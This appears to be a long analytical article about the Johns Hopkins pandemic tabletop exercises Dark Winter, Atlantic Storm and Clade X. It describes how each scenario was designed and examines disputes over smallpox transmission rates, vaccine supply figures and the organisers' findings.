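# Johns Hopkins pandemic tabletop exercises, from Dark Winter to Event 201

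## 2001: Dark Winter and how a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people take assigned roles, such as president or health minister, and decide how to respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. The organisers write the course of events, called the scenario, in advance. The people in the roles are called players, and the organisers who run the session and give them briefings and news are called controllers. No one treats patients or moves vaccine during the exercise, so it is cheap to run and suits people whose job is to make decisions.

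Between 2001 and 2019, the group now called the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research center in Baltimore, designed four tabletop exercises with various partners. Each simulated an epidemic, with senior figures in the leading roles. The last, Event 201, was held in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared, and simulated a coronavirus pandemic. From 2020 onwards, many people presented the exercises as proof that somebody had planned the real pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a separate organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, ran a similar exercise in 2021. The center's list, *Tabletop Exercises*, covers every entry below except NTI's.

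| Exercise | Date | Place | Organisers | Disease | Players' roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | 22–23 June 2001 | Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington | Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies; Center for Strategic and International Studies; ANSER; Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism | Smallpox | US National Security Council; governor of Oklahoma |
| Atlantic Storm | 14 January 2005 | Washington | Center for Biosecurity (Pittsburgh); Center for Transatlantic Relations (Johns Hopkins); Transatlantic Biosecurity Network | Smallpox | Leaders at a transatlantic summit |
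| Clade X | 15 May 2018 | Washington | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Fictional parainfluenza virus | Advisers to the US president |
| Event 201 | 18 October 2019 | New York | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; World Economic Forum; Gates Foundation | Fictional coronavirus | Members of an international pandemic board |
| NTI exercise | March 2021 | Online | NTI; Munich Security Conference | Fictional strain of monkeypox | International leaders and experts |
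| Catastrophic Contagion | 23 October 2022 | Brussels | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; World Health Organization; Gates Foundation | Fictional enterovirus | Health ministers and senior officials |

The center has changed its name and its university more than once. D. A. Henderson, the epidemiologist who had directed the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication programme, founded it at Johns Hopkins in 1998 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2019). In September 2003, Henderson and his colleagues Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby announced that they were dissolving it and opening a Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). All 20 staff members went with them, according to the university's magazine, Pitt Med. The group stayed in Pittsburgh for 13 years and then rejoined Johns Hopkins, this time inside the Bloomberg School of Public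 Health, the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl reported. Atlantic Storm therefore dates from the Pittsburgh years, and Johns Hopkins took part in it only through a different institute.

People hold such exercises for two reasons. One is to test an organisation's procedures. The staff who would respond to a real emergency respond to a mock one, and the organisers look for steps that fail. Germany hosted a tabletop exercise in 2020 and a ten-day field exercise in 2022 for a United Nations mission that investigates alleged biological attacks. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* describes a mission team of 19 experts from the UN's roster. The other reason is to teach senior people about a danger they have thought little about. In these exercises, the players need not hold the offices they play, and there may be no plan to test. On its *Dark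 Winter* page, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security calls the exercise "a teaching and training resource".

Dark Winter had two forerunners. Tara O'Toole's *Smallpox* (1999) is a date-by-date story, with no players, about an attack on an American city. In the story, the vaccine runs out within two months and the country has 15,000 cases by mid-June. In May 2000, health officials and three Denver hospitals responded to a simulated plague outbreak in the TOPOFF field exercise. The simulated outbreak reached 3,700 cases and 950 deaths by the end of the third day (Hoffman and Norton, *Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise*, 2000).

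### How the designers built it

The idea came from John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. O'Toole and Inglesby wrote and ran the exercise with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a non-profit research company.

In the late 1990s, advocates of biodefence had trouble getting a hearing, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff writes in a chapter of *Unprepared*. Defence officials did not think of disease as a security matter, and because a mass biological attack had never happened, nobody could say how likely one was. Lakoff describes Dark Winter as a teaching tool for those officials, and its designers said they wanted "to increase awareness of the scope and character of the threat". According to Pitt Med, the exercise was meant to shock influential people in Washington, and O'Toole told the magazine that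 it had "succeeded magnificently".

Dark Winter had no red team, the players who acted as the enemy in the political games that the RAND Corporation ran in the 1960s. Its players faced only the epidemic and one another. The designers also needed a transmission rate, the average number of people infected by one case. According to Lakoff, they reviewed 34 European smallpox outbreaks from 1958 to 1973 and chose the Yugoslav outbreak of 1972 as their model because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely one. They settled on a rate of ten, a figure that many scientists disputed, according to Scientific American.

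The players were prominent enough that people would listen to them afterwards. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president, and David Gergen, who had advised several presidents, played the national security adviser. James Woolsey played the director of the CIA and William Sessions the director of the FBI, jobs they had each held. John White played the secretary of defense, General John Tilelli the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Frank Wisner the secretary of state and George Terwilliger the attorney general. Margaret Hamburg, a former New York City health commissioner, played the health secretary, and Jerome Hauer played the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five working journalists also took part and questioned the president at a press conference.

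The final script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), describes four ways the players learned what was happening: briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. Everyone saw the clips and heard the briefings, but many memos went to only one or two people. Only the secretary of state received a list of other countries' vaccine stocks, and only the CIA director was told of emptied villages around a suspected research site in Iraq. The other players would not learn these facts unless the recipient mentioned them. The controllers, who had written the scenario, also sat in the meetings in junior roles and advised the president on what could be done about the epidemic. Inglesby, as an assistant to the health secretary, gave the medical briefing. O'Toole chaired a "Deputies Committee" that proposed each meeting's agenda and drew up the options.

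### Three meetings

The first meeting, held on the Friday evening, was set on 9 December 2002. The council had gathered to discuss Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border and whether to send more American forces to the Gulf. Memos listed deployments ranging from a visible gesture within five days to a much larger force that would require calling up reservists. Gergen then played a news clip from Oklahoma City, and Nunn announced that the health secretary had reported smallpox.

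There were 20 confirmed cases, all in Oklahoma City, and 30 suspected cases across Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. Inglesby put the case fatality rate, the share of people with the disease who die of it, at 30 per cent or more. No treatment existed. Vaccination could protect a person up to three or four days after exposure, but the attack had presumably happened on 1 December, eight days earlier. O'Toole explained the epidemic in generations. The first generation was the people infected by the attack. The second was everyone they infected, and those cases would begin to appear around 20 December.

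The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, and the three affected states had nearly 24 million inhabitants. Keating, in opening remarks that the organisers had written for him, wanted to promise vaccine to every Oklahoman within 72 hours. The Deputies Committee offered three plans, each of which set aside 2.5 million doses for the military:

- vaccinate patients' contacts and key workers only, which would leave 8.9 million doses on top of the military's share;
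- vaccinate everyone in Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia as well, leaving 6.1 million;
- do that and also ship vaccine to every state at once, leaving 1.4 million.

The script does not record what the players chose, but they described their choices at a hearing a month after the exercise, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (2002). Hamre told the committee that the council chose ring vaccination, in which health workers find each patient and vaccinate the people around them. The council also held back doses for emergency workers and any further outbreaks, ordered faster production and sent the secretary of state to look for vaccine abroad. In a sharp argument over the reserve, the national security people wanted doses for the troops, while those who knew state government replied that nurses and police were the front line in this war. Hamre's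 list of the night's decisions did not include any about the Gulf.

When the players returned on Saturday morning, the date in the scenario was 15 December. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense script now had 2,000 cases in 15 states, 300 deaths and 1.25 million vaccine doses left. Crowds had mobbed vaccination sites, and two people had died in a riot at one in Philadelphia. Twenty Oklahoma hospitals had closed. The Deputies Committee recommended compulsory isolation of patients, voluntary home isolation for their contacts, federal travel restrictions and penalties for spreading dangerous information. A memo to the attorney general summarised the law on quarantine, the use of troops at home and martial rule, and described the preconditions for martial rule as "unclear".

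Then Gergen read out a statement from a fictional governor of Texas, who had ordered his National Guard to help close the border with Oklahoma. The Guard answers to the state governor unless the president federalises it, which puts it under his own command. Nunn told the House Committee on Government Reform that his whole national security team had advised him to do so. Lakoff quotes the attorney general telling him that the question "got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. Nunn refused because he feared that guardsmen who believed they were protecting their own families would ignore a federal order, leaving him with anarchy as well as smallpox. He sent Keating out of the room to reason with Texas. Keating had closed Oklahoma's airports and roads to everything except essential supplies and medical staff. When one of the generals asked what authority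 he had to do that, he answered that he was the governor.

The third meeting was set on 22 December, when there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine. Ten foreign countries were affected according to the script, or fifteen according to the center's later web page. No vaccine remained, and new supplies were at least four weeks away. Hamre testified that by then the council could see it would probably have to restrict people's movements by force. An Iraqi defector blamed Baghdad, but no forensic evidence supported the claim. Half an hour before the end, newspapers received anonymous letters that threatened further attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Gulf within a week. The exercise ended with the epidemic still growing and the attacker unidentified.

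O'Toole's last briefing contained the figures that people have repeated most often since:

| End of generation | Date | Total cases | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 December | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 January | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 20 January | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 6 February | 3 million | 1 million |

The table is simple arithmetic. Each line is ten times the one above it, because the assumed transmission rate is ten. The lines are 17 days apart, and a third of the cases die. In their note to the slide, the designers wrote, "These numbers are highly speculative".

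### What the organisers wrote and what the players decided

In October 2001, while investigators were still tracing real anthrax letters, Mary Landrieu opened a Senate hearing by saying that Dark Winter was created to teach. She also called it "a test of our ability to react to a biological attack" (Senate Committee on Armed Services, *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism*, 2002). Calling it a test is hard to defend, because a test must be possible to pass and Lakoff argues that no decision in this exercise could have averted disaster.

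*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) states that decisions were worked into the scenario as far as possible, so that the players' key choices affected the outcome. The script suggests that the players had little influence. The 2,000 cases at the second meeting all came from the attack on 1 December. By the council's first meeting, on 9 December, vaccine could no longer help anyone infected in the attack, so nothing the players chose on Friday night could have changed that number. Their choices could in principle have reduced the second generation of cases, but the closing projection still applies the full factor of ten to it.

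The vaccine account suggests the same. According to the script, 1.75 million doses went to the armed forces and the National Guard between the first two meetings, 3 million to Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania, and 6 million to twelve other states. These shipments total 10.75 million doses and leave exactly the 1.25 million that the players found on Saturday morning. The contacts whom the council had chosen to vaccinate hardly appear in these figures. The shipments to the twelve other states may well follow from the council's decision to keep a reserve for further outbreaks. The 3 million doses do not follow from that decision, since the script attributes them to "growing political pressure" during days that the exercise skipped. A real president might also have given way to the governors, but Nunn had no chance to refuse them.

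The organisers scripted the shortage, the riots, the failing hospitals and the Texas border closure. The players chose ring vaccination, gave emergency workers priority and refused to take over the Texas Guard, and Keating closed his own state's roads. But the organisers also scripted some of Keating's decisions in advance, because the news summary for the second meeting has him closing schools and cancelling public gatherings.

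The center published five findings, which do not all rest on the same kind of evidence. The third says that American hospitals, public health agencies and vaccine makers have no surge capacity, meaning the ability to meet a sudden rise in demand. This may have been true, but the exercise did not discover it. Inglesby had told the players so on the first evening, in a slide that read "No surge capacity in health care system". Hoffman and Norton reported better evidence from Denver the year before, where real health staff found that they could not isolate plague patients because the hospitals had too many people and too few workers and empty rooms. The first finding, that a biological attack could threaten vital national interests through mass casualties and civil disorder, likewise describes the scenario. It holds if the scenario is realistic, which two days of discussion could not settle.

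The fourth and fifth findings came partly from the script and partly from the players. The fourth was that dealing with the media would be an immediate challenge. The organisers wrote the hostile news coverage, but the press conference was live, and Nunn told the House Committee on Government Reform how it felt to have to reassure the country with no reliable information to give it. The fifth concerned the ethical, political and legal difficulty of containing a contagious disease. The script made those difficulties acute by requiring the vaccine to run out, and the players added their own perplexity about what to do next. Nunn said isolation was the only other strategy, "but you don't know who to isolate".

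The second finding, that "fault lines" between federal, state and local government, and between agencies, would hamper the response, depends most on how the players behaved. The Texas announcement was a provocation, but nobody had told the president's advisers to recommend one thing and the president to do another, or told a general to challenge a governor's authority over his own roads. The players had long careers in government, and they disagreed about who was in charge. O'Toole and colleagues also drew their first lesson, that leaders are unfamiliar with biological attacks and with the policies open to them, from the players' comments and decisions. O'Toole recalled in Pitt Med that one senior defence official said at the debriefing that he had felt tentative in his decisions for the first three-quarters of the exercise. Both findings rest on a dozen people over one evening and the following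 day, and someone else playing the president might have taken the advice to federalise the Guard.

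## 2001 to 2005: the dispute over smallpox assumptions, and Atlantic Storm

Several Dark Winter players described the exercise to a House committee in July 2001. That September, days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Randy Larsen, one of the exercise's designers, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on it. In *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, the anthropologist Barrett (2006) writes that briefings for Cheney and the national security adviser led to support for a national smallpox vaccination campaign. His only source for this claim is SourceWatch, a collaboratively edited website, though as a critic of the exercise he had no reason to flatter it.

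In November 2001 the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, and by January 2005 health officials had repeatedly said that the country had enough for everyone, according to CIDRAP News' *Smallpox exercise shows shortages of vaccine* (2005). In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a vaccination campaign. Its first stage was meant for about 500,000 hospital and public health workers who would treat the first patients in an attack, but only about 40,000 accepted.

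It is hard to say how much of this Dark Winter caused. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had signed a contract for 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise. The hijackings and the anthrax letters came after the exercise but before the much larger order, and Cheney would probably have listened to almost any briefing on mass casualties that September. Neither attack involved smallpox, however, so the attacks alone do not explain why the government spent so heavily on that disease. Most plausibly, they made the money available, and Dark Winter helped to direct some of it towards a danger that officials had already recognized.

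In Barrett's summary of their testimony to Congress, the players asked not only for vaccine but also for investment in public health and emergency services, coordination at every level of government, quarantine laws that protected civil liberties, and candour with the public. Barrett argues that these requests had little effect compared with the alarm that the exercise raised. He also cites a 2003 survey of 539 local health agencies, in which 53 per cent reported that preparing for bioterrorism had taken significant resources from work such as prenatal care and school immunisation. ANSER, which had helped to design Dark Winter, benefited from the new priorities when the Department of Homeland Security chose it in 2004 to run the Homeland Security Institute.

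### Ten, three or two

Dark Winter's critics concentrated on its transmission rate of ten, which the designers wrote as 1:10. By the fourth generation the projection has applied that figure three times, so a modest change in the rate makes a very large change in the result. Here are the new cases in each generation, starting from the 3,000 people whom the fictional attackers infected:

| Generation | At 1:10 | At 1:3 | At 1:2 |
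|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 27,000 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 3,000,000 | 81,000 | 24,000 |

At a transmission rate of 1:3, the fourth generation of cases is 37 times smaller than at the 1:10 rate the players faced. An epidemic of that size would still be a national emergency.

The most detailed challenge came from the CDC within six months of the exercise. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) reviewed published and unpublished reports of outbreaks in which investigators had counted how many people each patient infected. In most of these outbreaks, the average was below two. Older records also suggested that smallpox seldom spread through casual contact. In Sheffield in 1887–88, 59 per cent of unvaccinated people who shared a house with a patient caught the disease,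 compared with 7.5 per cent of unvaccinated people in the general population. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, Ali Maow Maalin in 1977, had 161 known contacts. At least 12 of them were unvaccinated and had met him face to face, and none fell ill.

These averages are less damaging to Dark Winter than they look. Any outbreak that has ended must average less than one infection per case, because every patient except the first caught the disease from another patient in the count. In Cardiff in 1962, one patient infected 18 others, yet the average across all 47 cases was 0.97. The average reflects how well people controlled the outbreak as much as how infectious the virus was. Many of the populations had also been vaccinated. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that the rate among Americans, who were by then largely unprotected, might exceed two, but wrote that nobody could reliably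 show how likely this was. They ran their own model at rates of 2, 3 and 5.

Their figures for the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, on which the designers had modelled Dark Winter, show where the rate of ten new infections per case comes from. A pilgrim returning from Mecca infected 11 people, who infected 140 more, or about 13 each; one of the 11 infected 38. The 140 then infected only 23, or 0.2 each, and the outbreak ended. A rate of ten is therefore fair, even slightly low, for the weeks before anyone recognised the disease. But Dark Winter's closing projection kept using it for two generations after the government had begun to respond. If the rate had been ten for one generation and then fallen to 0.2, the third generation would have been 6,000 cases instead of 300,000.

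In late 2001, the British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach instead estimated R0, the transmission rate when nobody is immune and no control measures have begun, at between 3.5 and 6. HealthDay, a health news service, reported that they used records from Boston in 1721, London in the 1830s and Kosovo in 1972, and put remaining immunity in Western populations at about 18 per cent. An R0 in their range would produce between 129,000 and 648,000 new cases in the last of Dark Winter's four generations. But Gani and Leach also calculated that an early case might infect up to 12 people, because the disease spreads so effectively in hospitals that have not yet identified it. Both sides of the argument could therefore cite their work.

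A later review, *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), supports the point about hospitals. It covers 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The first case infected a median of two people, and most outbreaks ended within one generation with fewer than five cases. The median was 12 in outbreaks confined to hospitals and one in those confined to the community. Much of the dispute over whether each smallpox case infects ten people or two comes from averaging these settings or choosing one of them.

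The designers defended their transmission rate in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*. They had combined the European outbreak data with an assumption that 20 per cent of Americans still had some immunity. With so little protection, and with doctors who had never seen smallpox and would diagnose it late, they thought a lower rate would be unreasonably optimistic. This argument is good for the second generation of cases but poor for the fourth, which ends two months after the first diagnosis. The fictional country had run out of vaccine by then, but it could still have isolated patients. In Meltzer and colleagues' model, which began with 100 infected people and a rate of three, quarantine alone could stop the spread if health workers removed at least half of those with symptoms every day. That would be extremely hard, and the players might well have failed, but the projection did not account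 for any attempt.

The best-known critic, Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar at the University of Maryland, joined the dispute later. In a December 2005 report for the US Army War College, he argued that officials and experts had systematically exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism. According to Bain and Cirincione's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), he objected that Dark Winter's transmission rate of ten was three times the historical average of three. Three is a reasonable middle figure, but no single historical average exists. Meltzer and colleagues found a lower average and Gani and Leach a higher one because they measured different things.

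### What happened in Kosovo

Barrett makes a different objection. He accepts that the Yugoslav outbreak grew as fast as the designers believed, but asks why. Kosovo had 5 per cent of Yugoslavia's population and 71 per cent of the cases. Most of its people were ethnic Albanians who had long suffered discrimination. The province had fewer and worse clinics and poorer roads than the rest of the country, and no major medical laboratory. Village surveys found that up to 30 per cent of people were unvaccinated.

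When the government recognised the disease, it sent 65 vaccination teams. Forty consisted of soldiers, few of whom spoke Albanian or knew how to vaccinate properly. The teams tried ring vaccination, the strategy that Dark Winter's players would later choose. It depends on patients naming the people they have met, and few Kosovo Albanians trusted the authorities enough to do so. Many believed that the vaccine caused abortions, and when soldiers began vaccinating pregnant women, some suspected a plot to exterminate them. Then 29 cases appeared in Belgrade, and the government diverted vaccine from Kosovo to the capital.

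The players of Dark Winter heard none of this. The designers applied the growth rate from Yugoslavia to a population in which, by Barrett's account, everyone was equally likely to infect everyone else. Vaccine ran out in their scenario, but mistrust did not slow vaccination. Barrett thinks the players would have learned more from the history of earlier outbreaks than from briefings about Iraq. He says the suggestion that Iraq was responsible brought a political agenda into the exercise.

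Barrett anticipates the objection that a National Security Council in an emergency would not sit through a lecture on Kosovo, and answers that knowing what had failed there would have saved the council time. That seems right, at least about ring vaccination. His explanation of the outbreak's size is less secure, because a shortage of clinics does not explain the infections caught in hospital. Of the 175 patients, 84 caught smallpox in hospital, according to Meltzer and colleagues, and the man who infected 38 people had passed through three hospitals. Barrett also concedes that without foreign help Yugoslavia might have followed the course that Dark Winter predicted. The country vaccinated 18 million people to end the outbreak, or more than 100,000 doses for each case.

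### Atlantic Storm

The next exercise, Atlantic Storm, also used smallpox but had an international setting. On 14 January 2005, about ten current and former senior officials met in Washington to play leaders at a transatlantic summit. Madeleine Albright, the former secretary of state, played the US president. Gro Harlem Brundtland played the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), a post she had held until 2003. O'Toole, Inglesby and Larsen were again among the organisers, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the German Marshall Fund and NTI funded the exercise.

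The organisers wanted an audience, and the Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* page lists about a hundred observers, including diplomats, congressional staff, health officials and reporters from *Le Monde*, *Die Zeit* and *The Economist*. Anders Tegnell, later the public face of Sweden's response to COVID-19, was one of the experts the organisers consulted on the design, and he also observed the exercise. BBC *Newsnight* broadcast a report three days later.

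In the scenario, a terrorist group had released smallpox in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Rotterdam, Warsaw, New York and Los Angeles. The leaders happened to be together when the first cases appeared. Unlike Dark Winter, which skipped days between meetings, Atlantic Storm ran in real time. According to the organisers' report, *Navigating the Storm* (2005), by Bradley Smith and colleagues, the number of reported cases rose from 51 to 3,320 during the day. All these people had caught smallpox before the summit began, so the players' decisions could not have changed that number, as with Dark Winter's first 2,000 cases. The players had to decide how to respond before they knew how large the epidemic was.

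The players argued first about vaccine. The world had about 700 million doses, enough for a tenth of its people, and a few countries held most of them. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands could vaccinate their whole populations. Canada could vaccinate about 20 per cent, Italy and Sweden about 10 per cent and Turkey 1 per cent. The exercise used real stock figures, and many players had not known how little vaccine their own countries had.

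Turkey asked its NATO partners to send vaccine at once. Albright answered that the American public objected to sharing it with countries that had not supported the war in Iraq. In Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*, Smith, who directed the project, said that in a real crisis voters would press even a well-supplied government to look after its own people before helping close allies, whether or not that made sense for public health.

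Diluting the vaccine was one way to avoid the choice. At five to one, Italy's stock would cover about half its population instead of a tenth. CIDRAP News reported that American scientists supported dilution and that recent US trials had shown the diluted vaccine still worked, but that the Europeans opposed it. The leaders also begged one another not to close their borders, which would spread panic and damage their economies, but Germany and the Netherlands closed theirs.

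The players then disagreed about who should be in charge. They discussed Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. In one sense it applied, since several members had been attacked at once. But Turkey needed vaccine, and Article 5 lets each ally decide what help to give. Some players preferred the European Union or the United Nations. They eventually settled on WHO, though Albright agreed reluctantly because some American groups distrusted the UN. Brundtland warned them that WHO's budget was about the same as a medium-sized English hospital's. WHO had 2.5 million doses of smallpox vaccine in Geneva, fewer than Dark Winter's council had set aside for the military alone.

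### How large an attack

The organisers of Atlantic Storm dropped Dark Winter's rate of ten new infections per case. Smith told Relias Media that they had used a rate of three and had tried to choose estimates that a broad range of CDC and public health officials would accept. They also assumed that control measures would work, so after the second generation the rate fell to one new infection for every four cases. Both assumptions are much easier to defend than Dark Winter's.

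The projection was still very large, at 660,000 cases. The size of the attack can be calculated from the assumed transmission rates. Each person infected in the attack leads to three cases in the second generation and 0.75 in the third, for a total of 4.75 including the original case. Dividing 660,000 by 4.75 gives about 139,000 people infected on the first day, or about 23,000 in each city. If each later case continued to infect an average of 0.25 people until the epidemic died out, the total would be five cases for each original one, and the attack would have infected 132,000 people.

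Dark Winter's attackers had infected 3,000 people. Atlantic Storm used a moderate transmission rate but an attack about 46 times as large. If Atlantic Storm's rates had been applied to Dark Winter's attack, the epidemic would have ended at about 14,000 cases. Smith was right that his transmission rate was conservative, but it no longer determined the scale of the disaster.

The vaccine shortage depended on the same assumption. Meltzer and colleagues found that health workers in past outbreaks had used a median of 2,155 doses per case, with a range from fewer than ten to more than 100,000. At the median, 14,000 cases would require about 30 million doses, which the countries in the exercise could together have spared. The 660,000 cases would require 1.4 billion doses, twice the world's supply.

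Published death tolls for the exercise differ. Relias Media gave nearly 90,000 worldwide. The *Washington Post*, according to CIDRAP News, gave 45,000 in the United States and millions worldwide. Millions of deaths cannot come from 660,000 cases, so the *Post*'s worldwide figure must either cover a much longer period or be wrong. At Dark Winter's 30 per cent fatality rate, 660,000 cases would mean about 200,000 deaths.

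Leitenberg's criticism of Atlantic Storm focused on the attack. In the passage that Bain and Cirincione quote, he accused the organisers of "grossly misleading assumptions" about how easily terrorists could produce and spread the virus. He pointed out that neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme had ever achieved what the scenario attributed to a small group. In January, before Leitenberg's report came out, Smith had told Relias Media that such an attack was not far-fetched, because civilian industries commonly used comparable technology. This does not answer Leitenberg's objection, because the two governments also had access to industrial technology, along with large budgets and many years to work. Since the size of the attack accounts for nearly all of the projected cases, this objection is more serious than the one about Dark Winter's transmission rate.

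It matters less for the recommendations. Smith and colleagues urged governments to give WHO authority and resources to match what they expected of it, to develop and stock more vaccines and drugs, and to treat other countries' preparedness as part of their own security. They also wanted leaders to learn about biological threats before a crisis and to plan how they would communicate with one another and the public. The case for larger vaccine stocks rests on the real figures for Italy, Sweden and Turkey, which did not depend on the exercise. The exercise showed that those figures surprised experienced politicians. Klaas de Vries, a former Dutch interior minister, said, "It was a shock how little prepared many countries were".

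The recommendation on WHO draws more on what the players did. Smith recalled that they turned to WHO immediately as an honest broker, whereas the press reports describe a long argument and grudging American consent. Either way, the leaders gave the job to WHO even though it had just told them it could not afford to do it. They had little alternative because, as Smith said, nations had no system for sharing scarce medical supplies. The European Union had considered a common stockpile but shelved the idea because its members could not agree on who would receive the vaccine.

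## 2018 and 2019: Clade X and Event 201

By 2018, smallpox was a weaker scenario than it had been in 2001. The United States had enough vaccine for everyone, and the experts behind Atlantic Storm had said that an outbreak in a world with vaccine stocks was not the worst case, according to Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation*. For its next two exercises, the center, now back at Johns Hopkins, invented viruses that no existing vaccine could stop. It livestreamed both exercises and recruited company executives as players for Event 201.

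The new viruses spread less readily than the smallpox in Dark Winter, where each case infected ten other people. Each case infected two or three others in Clade X and an average of 1.7 in Event 201. Even these rates, which are hard to call alarmist, produce a catastrophe over enough rounds of infection if nothing slows the spread. At 1.7, one case leads to about 200 new cases in the tenth round and about 40,000 in the twentieth. The death tolls in both exercises therefore depend on how long the epidemic runs before a vaccine arrives and how little people manage to slow it in the meantime.

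### Clade X

On 15 May 2018, in a Washington hotel, the *Clade X* players acted as a committee of government leaders advising the president, watched by nearly 150 invited guests. Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary, as she had in Dark Winter, and Tara O'Toole, who had helped to write Dark Winter, played the secretary of homeland security. Julie Gerberding played the director of the CDC, a post she had held from 2002 to 2009, and Tom Daschle played the Senate majority leader, also a post he had held. John Bellinger played the secretary of state, Jim Talent the secretary of defense and Jamie Gorelick the attorney general, while Jeffrey Smith represented the CIA. Susan Brooks, a serving congresswoman from Indiana, also took part. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* page mentions ten players but profiles only these nine.

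Four meetings covered five months of the epidemic. The case numbers below come from slides the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) showed the players, except those for the first meeting, which come from Business Insider.

| Meeting | Time since first illness | Cases | Deaths | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 4 weeks | More than 400 | 50 | Suspend flights from Germany and Venezuela? Send medical teams to Venezuela? |
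| 1 June | 6 weeks | More than 5,056 | More than 632 | Take federal control of a quarantine in Massachusetts? Bring Americans home from affected countries? |
| 17 June | 8 weeks | 34,172 | 7,399 | What to do about hospitals that refuse patients? Send troops to Jordan? |
| 15 September | 5 months | About 8.7 million | About 3.1 million | Who should get vaccine first? |

The virus was a new parainfluenza, part of a family of viruses that usually cause colds. About half of those infected fell only mildly ill but could still infect others. About 20 per cent of the rest died even with good care, for an overall case fatality rate of about 10 per cent. By the second meeting, investigators suspected that somebody had engineered the virus, and a group called A Brighter Dawn, which wanted to reduce the human population, claimed responsibility. Eric Toner, who led the design of the exercise, based the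 group largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He told Business Insider that a similar virus could emerge naturally and would require much the same response.

The briefings gave the players reasons on both sides of each question. A poll showed that 65 per cent of the public wanted to stop flights from Germany and Venezuela, and Australia, China and Singapore had already done so. But 40,000 people a week flew in from Germany, and a ban would violate international agreements. The president suspended travel for four weeks and sent no medical teams to Venezuela. The first suspected American cases still appeared before the next meeting.

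Unlike in Dark Winter, nobody at the table in Clade X played the president. The players gave advice and learned his decisions from slides at the next meeting. The published slides contain only one version of each decision and one set of case numbers, so the advice probably had little effect on the epidemic, although the organisers may have prepared alternatives. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* describes the failure of travel bans as an early lesson of Clade X, but the designers had written that failure into the scenario. The Massachusetts question resembled the one about the Texas Guard in 2001, but this time the state's governor agreed to maintain the quarantine himself.

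At the last meeting, a manufacturer expected to make 5 million doses of vaccine a month at first. The players could hold a lottery, give priority to people with essential jobs, such as health workers, soldiers and utility staff, or give priority to those who would benefit most from vaccination, such as the old and the very young. According to the slides, there were 29.5 million people in the first priority group and 85 million in the second. At the initial rate, and if one dose was enough, vaccinating the first group would have taken six months and the second seventeen.

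News reports gave very different death tolls for Clade X because the organisers published several. When play ended, about 3.1 million people had died, some 3,500 of them in the United States. An epilogue then raised the toll to 150 million, including 15 million Americans. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) says these deaths occurred "within a year", while Business Insider places them 20 months after the outbreak began. The two dates nearly agree if the year starts at the last meeting. The largest figure, 900 million, appeared in a Fox News headline as the mock virus's death toll, but it was Toner's estimate of what could happen if every attempt at a vaccine kept failing. Since 900 million is more than a tenth of the world's population, a virus with a fatality rate of 10 per cent could kill that many only if almost everyone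 caught it and many patients died for lack of care.

The epilogue's toll of 15 million American deaths was also more than seven times the top of the range the players had worked with. The forecast in the June briefing was 500,000 to 2 million American deaths over the next year.

The center ended the day with six recommendations for the United States:

- develop the ability to make vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months;
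- build a strong global health security system;
- build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic;
- plan how to use all of the country's hospitals and other health care in a catastrophe;
- adopt an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks;
- prepare national security officials for epidemics.

These recommendations were already on the closing slides, so they reflect what the organisers believed before the exercise began. The center published them the same day and said it would summarise the players' unscripted discussions in the following weeks. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that biosecurity experts had often concentrated on vaccines and neglected the "middle game" of finding enough workers and supplies to test and treat people, trace their contacts and quarantine them. The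 third and fourth recommendations address these tasks, but Scientific American reports that discussion afterwards favoured vaccines.

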